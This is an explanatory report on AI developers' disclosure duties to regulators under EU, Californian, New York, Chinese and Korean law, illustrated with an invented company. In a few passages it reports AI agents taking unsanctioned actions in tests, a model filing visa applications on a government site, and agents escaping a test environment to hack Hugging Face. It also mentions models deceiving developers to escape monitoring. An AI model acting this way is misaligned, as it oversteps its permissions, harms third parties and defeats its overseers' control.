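# What AI developers must tell regulators, and what happens when they withhold it

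## What regulators ask AI developers for, and why they have to ask

An AI developer is a company that builds an AI model or system and puts it on the market; European Union law calls such a company a provider. Public authorities supervise developers for reasons that include product safety, the privacy of people whose data was used in training, and the risk that someone will use a very capable model to make a weapon or break into computers. To supervise a developer, an authority needs to know how the company built its system, what the tests showed, and what has happened since people began using it. The company holds nearly all of this information. The law requires developers to write some of it down and submit it. The authority has to ask for the rest, and the developer might answer fully, answer in part, claim that the material is a trade secret, or refuse.

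### What the finished product does not show

Regulators of older products often have an easier time. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crashes cars into walls with dummies inside and publishes the measurements. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) contrasts this with the way the government tests AI. The agency's engineers need a car to run these crash tests, but they don't need the manufacturer's own account of it.

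Researchers can learn a good deal by questioning a chatbot, but the model behind it is a very large set of learned numbers, called weights, and nobody can simply read off from them which texts the company used in training. Outside testers can also easily miss rare faults. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice in one conversation out of 100,000. A tester who holds 1,000 conversations has roughly a 1 per cent chance of seeing it, while a service with ten million conversations a day will produce about a hundred cases daily, and only the company has the logs. The company can also change the model or the filters around it overnight, so the version a regulator tries in June may not be the one that did harm in May. Nor does the product show the results of the company's own tests, so an outsider cannot tell whether the model failed a test or nobody ran it.

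Even if researchers understood models completely, policymakers would still lack facts that developers hold. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by an international group of experts, treats this as a separate problem from the gaps in the science and gives training data as one example. Researchers have shown that filtering the data can keep a model from learning about biological threats, but an outsider who does not know what a company filtered will struggle to judge whether it took that precaution.

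An AI system's behavior depends not only on the model and its data but also on the instructions and filters around the model and on what users do with it, so handing over the model would still leave some questions unanswered. Disputes tend to concentrate on access to the model and its data. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (2026) lists seven sources of advantage that developers have over people seeking evidence from them, including the model, documentation, usage logs and technical infrastructure.

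The difficulty is greatest with models that a company uses only in-house. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers increasingly use very capable models for their own AI research. When a product is on the market, outsiders can at least learn about it from user complaints and from researchers and competitors who examine it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) argues that an internal system provides none of this information, so a regulator cannot even confirm independently that it exists. The same paper describes a circular problem in the law. To show that a statute covers a company, the regulator needs facts about computing power, capabilities and use, but it may have no authority to demand those facts until it has shown that the statute applies.

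Companies publish some of this voluntarily, but less than one might expect. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), an annual scoring of how open AI developers are, found that the average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Part of that fall may come from changes to the index, which introduced new indicators in 2025 and rated Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. Companies published least about training data, training compute, and the use and effects of their models after release, which are the hardest things for an outsider to work out alone.

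### Design details, evaluation results and operating details

Tern, an invented company, sells a chatbot to the public. A regulator might want three kinds of information from it.

*Design details* concern how Tern built the system: its architecture, training data, computing power, training methods, model weights and source code. A regulator might ask where Tern got the text it trained on, and whether that text included private messages or medical records. It might also ask how much computing power the training took. Some laws apply only to models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power, so the answer can determine whether Tern has extra duties.

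*Evaluation results* are the findings from tests of the model's abilities, faults and safeguards, together with the methods used. Before launch Tern presumably checked whether the chatbot would help someone make a poison, or encourage a user who talked about suicide. A regulator needs to know how often it failed, whether staff tested the version that went on sale or an earlier one, and whether they left the safety filters on. The method matters as much as the score. A failure rate of 2 per cent over fifty politely worded questions is a much weaker finding than the same rate over ten thousand determined attempts to break the safeguards, and a regulator cannot tell which it has from the percentage alone.

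*Operating details* cover how Tern runs the system and what happens in use: monitoring, logs, security measures, incidents and internal deployment. A regulator might ask how many complaints about self-harm Tern received in the past six months and what it did about them, how long it keeps records of conversations, and whether its staff already use a stronger model that the public has not seen, and for what work. According to *Barriers to Evidence*, records from after release are the primary source on how a system behaves in practice.

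These categories overlap. Tern's safety filter is a design detail when the company explains how it works, an evaluation result when the company reports how many harmful requests got past it in a test, and an operating detail when someone counts what it blocked on a given day. Charnock and colleagues divide what developers should disclose about internal models differently, into capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance. Still, it helps to ask which kind of information a dispute concerns, because the risks of handing it over range from embarrassment, which could follow if Tern's complaint statistics were stolen, to a thief running the chatbot himself, which could follow if its weights were.

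### Four degrees of obligation

A law can require Tern to *publish* a document that anyone, including the regulator, can read. Tern writes the document and decides how much to disclose under any headings the law sets.

It can require Tern to *file* information with an authority without being asked, on a schedule or after an event such as a serious incident. According to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, New York's law on frontier models (the most capable ones) requires a large developer to file a disclosure statement with an office of the state's Department of Financial Services before it develops, deploys or operates such a model in New York, and to renew the statement every two years. This partly breaks the circle described above, since the company has to come forward. California's equivalent, SB 53, has no such register, and the state has to work out which companies the law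 covers.

A third possibility is that Tern must *hand over on request*, where the regulator chooses the question. Under Article 91 of the EU's AI Act, the AI Office, part of the European Commission, can require the provider of any general-purpose AI model to supply technical documentation and other evidence that it complies with the Act (Christoph, 2026, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*). A general-purpose model can do many tasks and go into many products, like the models behind chatbots. Tern still searches its own files and drafts its own reply.

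*Inspection* removes that step from Tern's control. Article 92 of the same Act lets the AI Office evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do it, with access through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code. The office can use this power when the documents it has obtained are not enough, or when its scientific panel raises an alert about systemic risk.

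Each step from publication to inspection gives the developer less control over what the authority sees, but takes more work and expertise from the authority. Its staff have to write the questions, read the answers and, for an inspection, know how to test a model that its developers may not fully understand. Christoph describes the AI Office's unit for the riskiest models as small and the supply of qualified outside evaluators as even smaller. He cites a report by the group Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 supervisory staff by 2030. An authority this short of staff and evaluators will probably rely mostly on written requests, even if the law allows it to inspect.

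Whether Tern must reply to such a request is a separate matter from what the request contains. The AI Office might have sent a provider identical questions in July 2026 and in September, but in July it could only engage informally. Its powers of compulsion took effect on 2 August, and from then on a refusal could by itself bring a fine, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The first requests under the Act date from that month. If a request is voluntary, Tern may decline, set conditions, or send a summary in place of the test data. It may still have good reasons to cooperate, such as wanting the government's help in finding faults or fearing what the government will do otherwise.

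A company can also reasonably give a regulator more detail than it publishes. An exact description of how Tern's filter recognises a dangerous request would help a regulator judge the filter, but it would also help an attacker get round it. The Transparency Index measures only public disclosure, so a developer with a poor score may have filed a great deal in private. But an authority with no power to demand the private version depends on the public one. When Google was late with its safety documents for Gemini 2.5, British lawmakers took the matter up on the basis of the company's public commitments, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline*.

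### The authorities

In the EU, the AI Office supervises general-purpose models. The AI Act places extra duties on the most capable ones, which it calls models with systemic risk. Many of the finished systems that companies build with AI are overseen by national market surveillance authorities, which check whether products in each member state meet the law. Privacy regulators ask about personal data under laws that mostly predate chatbots, and online safety regulators, such as Britain's Ofcom, ask about illegal content and harm to children. The United States has no single AI regulator, and as of August 2026 Congress had passed no general AI law, as Gold reported for CNN in *‘It feels like early COVID’*. Federal agencies use the powers they already have. The Federal Trade Commission covers consumer protection, the highway safety administration covers vehicles, and the Commerce Department covers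 exports. State attorneys general enforce their states' consumer laws and, in California, SB 53.

### Government testing by agreement

Britain's AI Security Institute, founded in November 2023, and its smaller American counterpart are two of the best-known government bodies that examine AI models. Neither is a regulator. They test models before release because developers let them, which gives them something close to inspection without the legal power to require it.

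The British institute has found dozens of vulnerabilities in models before their release, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri's *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026). It also reports behaviour that a developer might prefer not to publicise. In 122 test runs in late July 2026, it recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by agents running on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*. But the institute cannot compel a company to share a model. Its access depends on goodwill, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri describe that access as under threat.

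Pressure to change this grew during 2026. In July the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research group, called for a dedicated regulator with power to compel access to models and set conditions for their release, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). In August the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, defended voluntary testing but did not rule out legislation. In November the parliamentary Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed the lack of statutory powers for model access as one of ten gaps in British policy. The government has refused for now. In early December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a law requiring independent tests, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026). He argued that frontier development is concentrated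 in the United States and China, and that a country legislating alone could lose access to the technology. The EU, by contrast, has powers over any company offering a general-purpose model there, wherever its headquarters. But companies would give up a much larger market by leaving the EU, so Britain may not learn very much from its experience.

The American position is harder to describe. On 5 May 2026 the Commerce Department's testing centre, then called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, adding to earlier ones with OpenAI and Anthropic. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reported that the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, and that developers often supplied versions with reduced or no safeguards. Some regulators cannot demand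 access that deep. Within days the centre deleted the announcement at the White House's request, according to Gold. In June the administration stopped it from publishing its assessments, and Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* noted in July that nobody in the federal government or the companies was legally required to listen to it. According to ABC News, by November the centre had a new name, had no permanent head and reported informally to the White House.

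Meanwhile, a White House executive order of June 2026 set up a "voluntary framework" for reviewing frontier models and disclaimed any licensing requirement. Just Security argued that the president could not lawfully have imposed one without a statute. The administration finalised the framework in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

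The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* concludes that the framework is voluntary in name only. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* reports that on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to order Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its two newest models, and that the company cut off all customers to comply. Two weeks later OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The Center is a critic of the administration, but its inference about incentives seems right, because a company that has watched a competitor lose its product will think hard before declining an invitation. However, an export order can only stop a release, and does not oblige anyone to produce a document or answer a question truthfully.

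In October, Anthropic told the government that one of its models had submitted 20 visa applications through the State Department's public website during testing. The White House responded that all AI companies must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and called the process "not optional". *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) noted that officials had not made clear how they would enforce this or what the penalties would be. The White House statement mentions a memorandum of understanding with the companies but cites no statute. In September, President Trump had also asked the leading developers for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact, and by early November his administration had not said how it would check their compliance.

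## The records developers must keep and file

A regulator is most likely to get a document if the law already required the developer to write it, because failing to keep a required record is itself a breach. If the regulator asks for something the company never recorded, such as why its engineers dropped a safety test two years earlier, it will get at best a reconstruction from memory. The lists of required records in AI laws therefore largely determine what a regulator can find out later. The EU has the longest list. California and New York require less and make companies publish most of it, while China requires companies to submit documents before a chatbot opens to the public.

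### General-purpose models in the EU

Article 53 of the AI Act sets out the basic duties, which have applied to new general-purpose models since 2 August 2025. Companies have until August 2027 to bring older models into line. According to the European Commission's online text of *Article 53*, which includes the 2026 amendments, a provider must write technical documentation of the model, including its training, testing and evaluation results, and keep it up to date. It must also prepare separate information for companies that build the model into their own products, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content.

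The training summary is the only one of these documents that the Act makes public. In the Commission's template for it, issued in July 2025, the provider gives the date the model went on the EU market, names the large public datasets it used and lists the top 10 per cent of the internet domains it scraped, measured by volume. Smaller companies can list fewer. The provider keeps the technical documentation on file until the AI Office or a national authority asks for it.

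The EU AI Act's *Annex XI* sets the minimum contents of that documentation. The provider must give a general description of the model that covers its intended tasks, acceptable use rules, release date, architecture, number of parameters, types of input and output, and licence. It must also describe the training methods and the main design choices, with the reasons for them. It must record the type and source of the data it used, how it selected and filtered the data, and what it did to detect unsuitable sources and bias. Finally, it must state the computing power and time that training took and the model's known or estimated energy consumption.

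Nearly all of this is design detail. If a regulator wanted to know whether Tern, the invented chatbot company, had trained on private messages, the Annex XI file ought to help, since Tern must state the type and origin of its data. But Tern doesn't have to list individual documents. Annex XI requires information only "as appropriate to the size and risk profile of the model", and Tern is the first to judge how much detail that means.

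The Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, narrows this discretion somewhat. Signing is voluntary, but a company that has signed can rely on the Code to show that it complies, while any other company has to show the Commission that its own methods are adequate. The Code's transparency chapter includes a form that divides Annex XI into separate fields and marks who may see each one. Companies that build on the model get the release date, the licence, the limits on input and output, the technical requirements for connecting the model to a product, and similar items, which are roughly the contents of Annex XII. The fields on training methods, the reasons for design choices, the number of data points, computing power and energy are for authorities, and the AI Office sees them only if it asks. National authorities have to request them through the AI Office. Signatories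 keep each version of the form for ten years after the model goes on the market.

The form makes answers easier to compare, though they may not be very detailed. The recommended length for several of the prose fields is a few hundred words or fewer. A regulator who requests the form will therefore get a summary of how Tern trained its model, and will have to make another request to see the underlying engineering records.

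Providers that release a model under a free and open-source licence, and make its weights, architecture and usage information public, do not have to write the technical documentation or the information for product builders, unless the model has systemic risk. They must still produce the copyright policy and the training summary. The Commission can change both annexes by delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation. It can also use delegated acts to set how providers calculate computing power and energy, so that different companies' figures are comparable.

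### What the EU adds for systemic risk

The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training has used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold, or of learning that it will, and must include supporting evidence. It may argue that the model poses no such risk despite reaching the threshold. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk because of its abilities, its number of users or other criteria.

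Article 55 requires the provider to evaluate the model, which includes documenting adversarial tests, where testers try to make it misbehave. The provider must also assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the model and its hardware against intruders, and track serious incidents and report them "without undue delay". The second part of Annex XI requires the technical documentation to also describe in detail the evaluation methods and results, the adversarial tests and the fine-tuning.

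Under the Act alone, the notification and the incident reports are the main documents developers must send the AI Office without a request. Signatories to the Code of Practice agree to send much more. Each writes a safety framework, a company-wide document that defines levels of risk and commits the company to particular safeguards when a model reaches them. The signatory must send the unredacted framework to the AI Office within five business days of completing it.

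For each model with systemic risk, the signatory also sends a model report by the time the model goes on the EU market. A signatory acting in good faith can take up to 15 business days longer if it supplies an interim version. The report covers how the model behaves, how the signatory developed and uses it, which risks it examined, what the tests showed, what safeguards it chose and why it decided to go ahead. It also includes any reports from outside evaluators who examined the model. The signatory normally updates the report at least every six months for its most capable models.

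The model report has to include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the AI Office can ask for more. Five samples are far too few to check Tern's reported failure rate, but they would quickly show how hard its testers had tried to break the safeguards. Tern draws the samples itself, so the AI Office has to trust that they are random.

The Act's definition of a serious incident covers deaths and serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. The Code replaces "without undue delay" with deadlines and adds serious cybersecurity breaches:

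| What happened | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the weights | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

After that the company must send an update at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The reports must give the chain of events, the model's part in it, the harm and who suffered it, an analysis of the cause, and the company's response. The reporting period starts when the company becomes aware that its model was involved. This is sensible, since a company can't report what it doesn't know, but it means that a company with poor monitoring will rarely miss a deadline, even if it takes a long time to discover an incident.

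### Files for high-risk systems

Different EU rules cover finished systems in sensitive uses, such as software that ranks job applicants or assesses borrowers. The Act calls these systems high-risk, and their providers must compile a file under Annex IV before selling them. The file describes the system's purpose, design, data and accuracy, how people oversee it, and how the provider manages risks and will monitor the system after the sale. Providers must keep the file for ten years and any automatic system logs they control for at least six months.

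These files would often help a national authority more than the documentation of the underlying model, because the authority's complaint is likely to concern one employer's hiring tool. But the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments the EU adopted in 2026, postponed the duties until 2 December 2027 for the listed sensitive uses and until 2 August 2028 for AI inside products that already have their own safety laws, such as machinery. Until then, an Annex IV file may not exist when an authority asks for it.

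### California and New York

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026 and covers developers that have trained, or started training, a model using more than 10^26 operations. Its main duties fall on "large" developers, which together with their affiliates had revenues above $500 million in the previous year. Ziosi's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes the approach as trusting companies to design their own ways of managing risk and to disclose the evidence, while government bodies verify their claims.

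A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. When it deploys a new frontier model, it must also publish a transparency report. The report must include the model's release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions, a summary of the developer's catastrophic risk assessments and their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. The developer may redact trade secrets and some other material, provided it keeps the full version for five years. A smaller frontier developer has to publish only the basic facts.

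SB 53 has no counterpart to Annex XI and does not require developers to document a model's architecture, the reasons for its design or how much computing power it used. An older California law requires developers to post some documentation about training data, but a state official who wants design details has no standard file to request.

Large developers do have to send the state one kind of information that they don't publish. Their framework must cover models that only employees use, including the risk that a model evades the company's oversight (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Every three months, the developer sends California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from this internal use. California's law covers in-house models more directly than EU rules do, since most EU duties apply to models that a company puts on the market. A signatory of the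 EU Code must describe its internal use of a model in its model report, but there may be no report if the model never reaches the market.

The requirement's weakness is that it covers only a "summary" of "any" assessment. The company writes the summary itself, and SB 53 includes no procedure for the state to request the original. If the company makes no assessment that quarter, it has nothing to summarise, although it might then be breaking its own framework. A developer can also replace the three-month interval with another "reasonable schedule" by telling the office in writing.

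Developers must file incident reports with the same office within 15 days of discovering the incident. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The report need only give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a plain description, and whether it involved internal use.

SB 53's reporting duty covers much less than the EU Code's. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. Other harm counts if it results from a catastrophic risk, which SB 53 defines as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or of doing more than $1 billion of damage in a single incident. Deception by a model is the only category that doesn't require harm. It counts if the model deceives its developer to escape controls or monitoring, outside a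 test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

In 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported California's position that the hack did not reach SB 53's reporting threshold. OpenAI, which had earlier opposed the law, then asked the state to strengthen it, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). If the EU Code had covered the model the agents were running on, the five-day deadline would probably have applied, since the Code counts cyberattacks among serious cybersecurity breaches. In November, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced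 recommendations to widen incident reporting and require independent testing throughout training and deployment. The legislature would have to enact most of these changes.

The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have required large developers to record their safety tests in enough detail for someone else to repeat them. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition of an amendment, which became law in March 2026 and brought New York's rules close to California's, as IAPP's *The new frontier* recounts. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) welcomed this as a way to avoid a patchwork of state rules. The change probably does save companies some work, but New York gave up records that would let a regulator repeat a test, which are much more useful than a published summary of the result.

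The requirements New York kept mostly concern speed and registration. From 1 January 2027, developers must report a critical safety incident to an office in the Department of Financial Services within 72 hours of forming a reasonable belief that it occurred, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53*. Large developers must also file a disclosure statement there with their ownership structure and business addresses, and update it after a transfer of ownership or a material change. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) shows that New York's regulators can write rules to fill in the details, whereas California relies on recommendations to its legislature. Illinois has since enacted a third law of this kind, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier*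 (2026).

### China and South Korea

China regulates chatbots mainly through its 2023 Interim Measures for generative AI services. A company must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm if it offers the public a service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people, a description that fits almost any general chatbot. In practice, the company submits its documents to the local office of the Cyberspace Administration of China and waits for clearance before it launches. The documents include the assessment, the rules its workers followed when labelling training data, the keywords it blocks and its test questions. The technical standard behind these filings, first issued in 2024, requires at least 2,000 test questions and a manual check of at least 4,000 items of training data.

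A Chinese regulator thus holds, before launch, evaluation material that an American one may never see. But much of it concerns whether the chatbot produces politically forbidden content, which would reveal little about abilities such as breaking into computers. The filing duty depends on what the service does, regardless of how many operations were used to train the model, and the Interim Measures do not apply to a model that a company keeps to itself.

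Under Article 19 of the Measures, when the authorities inspect a service, the provider must explain the source, scale and type of its training data, its labelling rules and how its algorithm works, and must give them technical and data support. Officials must keep trade secrets confidential. Inspectors may well learn more this way than from a form with a word limit, because they can ask follow-up questions immediately. But the result depends heavily on the inspector, and Article 19 does not require the company to have kept good records beforehand.

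South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, resembles the European and Californian laws more closely. A decree sets the threshold for the most powerful systems at 10^26 training operations. Developers of systems above that threshold must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and submit the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. Companies that supply "high-impact" AI, for uses such as medical care, hiring and lending, must keep documents showing how they manage risks, explain results and provide human oversight. The ministry can demand material and send officials to investigate suspected breaches, but it has promised a grace period of at least a year in ordinary cases.

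### Ten times the computing power

Whether many of these duties apply at all depends on a count of operations. Engineers usually estimate the count for a model's main training run as six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens, the fragments of words it reads. A model with 300 billion parameters that reads 30 trillion tokens therefore takes about

6 × (3 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^13) = 5.4 × 10^25 operations.

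This is more than five times the EU's threshold for systemic risk and about half of California's, so the company would have to notify the AI Office but would not have to file anything with California under SB 53. European Commission guidelines also use a lower figure, 10^23 operations, together with an ability to generate text, speech, images or video, as the sign that a model is general-purpose. Later training also counts. SB 53 expressly adds the computation used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good answers, to that of the original run.

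Legislators chose computing power because a company can estimate it before training starts and because, for some years, models that used more of it tended to be more capable. California's threshold of 10^26 operations was meant to cover frontier models and exempt less advanced ones. On 4 December 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) revealed that Anthropic had used fewer than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier. The company has since clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning, as backslashN (2026) noted in *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong. The figure is therefore comparable with the count in SB 53, so most of the year's Claude models were not "frontier models" under Californian law.

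Kaplan wrote "most", and a reply to backslashN's post points out that Anthropic's largest models may still have exceeded the line. If even one did, Anthropic is a frontier developer and must publish a framework. But SB 53's duties apply to particular models. The framework covers the developer's frontier models, a transparency report must accompany a new frontier model, and developers must report only incidents involving a frontier model. SB 53 encourages incident reports for models below the line but doesn't require them. Anthropic could release a highly capable model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations and owe the state no document about it under SB 53.

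The EU's lower threshold works better. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said the company had been proposing since June to lower the threshold for large developers to 10^25, which would probably bring more Claude models under regulation, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report. That implies at least some of them fall between the two thresholds, where the EU's duties apply and California's don't. McCandlish also attributed much of the recent progress in AI to better algorithms. If he is right, the same number of operations will produce a more capable model each year, and a threshold of 10^25 will eventually miss important models too. The Commission could then designate them individually, a power that SB 53 does not give to California.

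McCandlish blamed reliance on SB 53's threshold of 10^26 training operations for leaving the Hugging Face hack outside regulation, but the threshold is only part of the explanation. Even if OpenAI had trained the model behind its agents with ten times that many operations, the hack would have been reportable only if it had involved an injury, damage on a catastrophic scale, or deception of OpenAI that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. Lowering the threshold without changing the definition of an incident could leave the next such hack unreported.

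A leading developer voluntarily told California that the state's threshold missed most of the developer's models. By McCandlish's account, this put the developer at some disadvantage, since laboratories usually keep such figures from competitors. SB 53 does not require anyone to tell the state the number of operations, so a less forthcoming company could be just over the threshold without officials knowing. The state's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to change the definitions, and SB 53 requires it to consider whether outsiders could verify them.

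### One model under both laws

Suppose Tern has revenues above $500 million, has signed the EU Code of Practice, and sells a model in the EU and California that took 2 × 10^26 operations to train. The table shows what the law in each place requires Tern to do with ten facts about that model. "Not recorded" means that neither the AI Act and Code nor California's AI disclosure laws specifically require Tern to write the fact down, though Tern may still have it somewhere.

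| Fact about the model | EU | California |
|---|---|---|
| Release date | Published, in the training summary | Published |
| Reasons for the main design choices | Available on request | Not recorded |
| Number of training operations | Filed, with the notification | Not recorded |
| Main sources of its training data | Published | Published in general terms, under the older law |
| Energy used in training | Available on request | Not recorded |
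| How often it helped testers with a biological weapon | Filed, in the model report | Published, as a summary |
| Sample answers from those tests | Filed, in the model report | Not recorded |
| Risks from Tern's own use of the model | Filed, in the model report | Filed, as a summary every three months |
| A theft of its weights that led to no injury | Filed, within five days | Not recorded |
| Number of user complaints last month | Not recorded | Not recorded |

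California's law gives the public better access to test results than the EU's does, and the state receives information about in-house use more often. The EU's law gives regulators much more information, particularly on design details. Neither law does much to get an authority the complaints figure, an operating detail that might be the first thing it wants after a scandal. The AI Office could still request the figure as additional information, but Tern might have sorted its complaints in a way that makes it hard to produce.

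The table depends quite heavily on its assumptions. If Tern had trained the model with 6 × 10^25 operations, the EU column would not change, but the California column would keep only the entry on training data. If Tern had kept the larger model but never signed the Code, the AI Office would have to request the results of the biological tests, and might find that Tern had kept no sample answers in a form it could hand over. Tern also might not have to report the theft, because the Act's own definition of a serious incident requires kinds of harm that the stolen weights may not yet have caused.

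## How the EU requests information from a model developer

To get test results from a developer that has not signed the Code of Practice, the AI Office would have to use Article 91 of the AI Act. The article has only five short paragraphs and no case law yet, so the best guides to its limits are two disputes over a similar power in competition law.

### From dialogue to reply

The European Commission's online text of *Article 91* allows the AI Office to hold a structured dialogue with a provider before it sends a request. The AI Office doesn't have to, and the provider cannot insist on one. The article does not describe the dialogue, but Tern could use it to explain which tests it ran and how it stores the results. The AI Office could then ask for files that exist, in a format Tern can produce.

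The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, a page of guidance, calls "technical compliance dialogues" with developers of the most advanced models "a first tool of choice". The Commission has held these talks since 2025 and may use its formal powers if the talks are not sufficient. It has five years from a breach to impose a fine. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which contains the procedural rules, an invitation to a structured dialogue or a request for information restarts the five years. The total cannot exceed ten years, not counting time that a case spends before the EU courts.

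The request can cover the documentation that Articles 53 and 55 require the provider to write, such as the Annex XI file, and "any additional information that is necessary" to assess whether the provider complies with the Act. "Necessary" applies only to the additional information, so the AI Office needs to explain very little when it asks for the Annex XI file, which Tern has to keep for this purpose. If the Office asks for the emails in which Tern's managers debated whether to launch, Tern can reasonably ask why they are necessary.

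The European Commission's letter requesting information must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information required and set a deadline. It must also mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The Commission can send the letter without opening formal proceedings against the company.

The provider or its representative must supply the information. If the provider is a company, this falls to the people authorised to act for it by law or by its own statutes. Lawyers can reply on a client's behalf, but the client remains "fully responsible" for what they send. If Tern's outside lawyers take a failure rate from an old slide deck and the real figure is three times higher, Tern has given an incorrect answer, even if nobody at the company read the letter before it went out. The Commission can fine only intentional or negligent conduct, but failing to check a lawyer's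 draft against the test results looks a lot like negligence.

### Deadlines and delivery

Neither Article 91 nor the procedural rules set a minimum period for answering a request for information. When the Commission sets the deadline, it must consider the relevant facts and law, the interests of those concerned and the need to keep the investigation moving. By contrast, a company that receives preliminary findings, the step before a fine, gets at least 21 days to respond. A response period starts on the next working day after the letter arrives, which is normally Monday if it arrives on a Friday.

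Tern can ask for an extension, but it must do so before the deadline and give reasons. The Commission then considers whether Tern has substantiated those reasons and whether the delay would harm the investigation. A general request for more time will probably fail. Tern has a better chance if it explains, for example, that the logs for the March tests are in an archive that takes three weeks to restore, particularly if it sends everything else on time.

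Developers must reply digitally with a qualified electronic signature, which EU law treats as equivalent to a handwritten one. The Commission counts a document as received on the day it sends an acknowledgement, so an answer uploaded late on the last evening may miss the deadline. A file that won't open, contains malware or has a signature the Commission cannot verify doesn't count as received, but the Commission must tell the sender and allow a reasonable time to fix the problem. Developers may use registered post or hand delivery only in exceptional circumstances.

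The rules also provide for companies to share information in real time or close to it, through a programming interface or similar means. The Commission decides the method and duration, and it may invite the provider to suggest alternatives. This could be useful for operating details. For example, a continuous count of the requests that Tern's filter blocks would be harder to alter afterwards than a quarterly summary.

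### Requests for the scientific panel

A panel of up to 60 independent experts advises the AI Office. The experts can't demand documents from a company themselves, but they can ask the Commission to do it. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) requires the expert who leads a task, called the rapporteur, to get support for the request from at least a third of the panel, or 20 people if all 60 places are filled. The rapporteur must also show that the task is impossible without the information and that the request covers no more than the task needs.

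The AI Office must decide within two weeks of receiving a complete request, and it must take trade secrets into account. If it agrees and the Commission obtains the material, only the rapporteur and the experts contributing to the task can see it, for a limited time. The rapporteur must first promise in writing to use it only for the stated purpose and describe how the group will keep it confidential. The AI Office can still refuse access if it foresees a security risk. Tern might worry less about the panel than about the AI Office, since few of the experts would see its files.

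### "Simple request for information"

Competition law lets the Commission ask a company for information "by simple request or by decision", in the words of the regulation at issue in the Court of Justice of the European Union's *HeidelbergCement v Commission* (2016). A company may decline to answer a simple request, but the Commission can fine it for answering falsely. A company must answer a request made by decision, and if it doesn't, the Commission can fine it and add a penalty for each day of delay. Clifford Chance's *EC competition law requests for information after the CJEU's Cement judgments* (2016) describes simple requests as more common. Article 67 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, contains the same two options.

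Article 91 has only one kind of request, and it combines features of both.

| | Simple request | Request by decision | Article 91 request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the Commission fine a false answer? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Can it fine a company for not answering? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Must the letter mention the right to go to court? | No | Yes | No |

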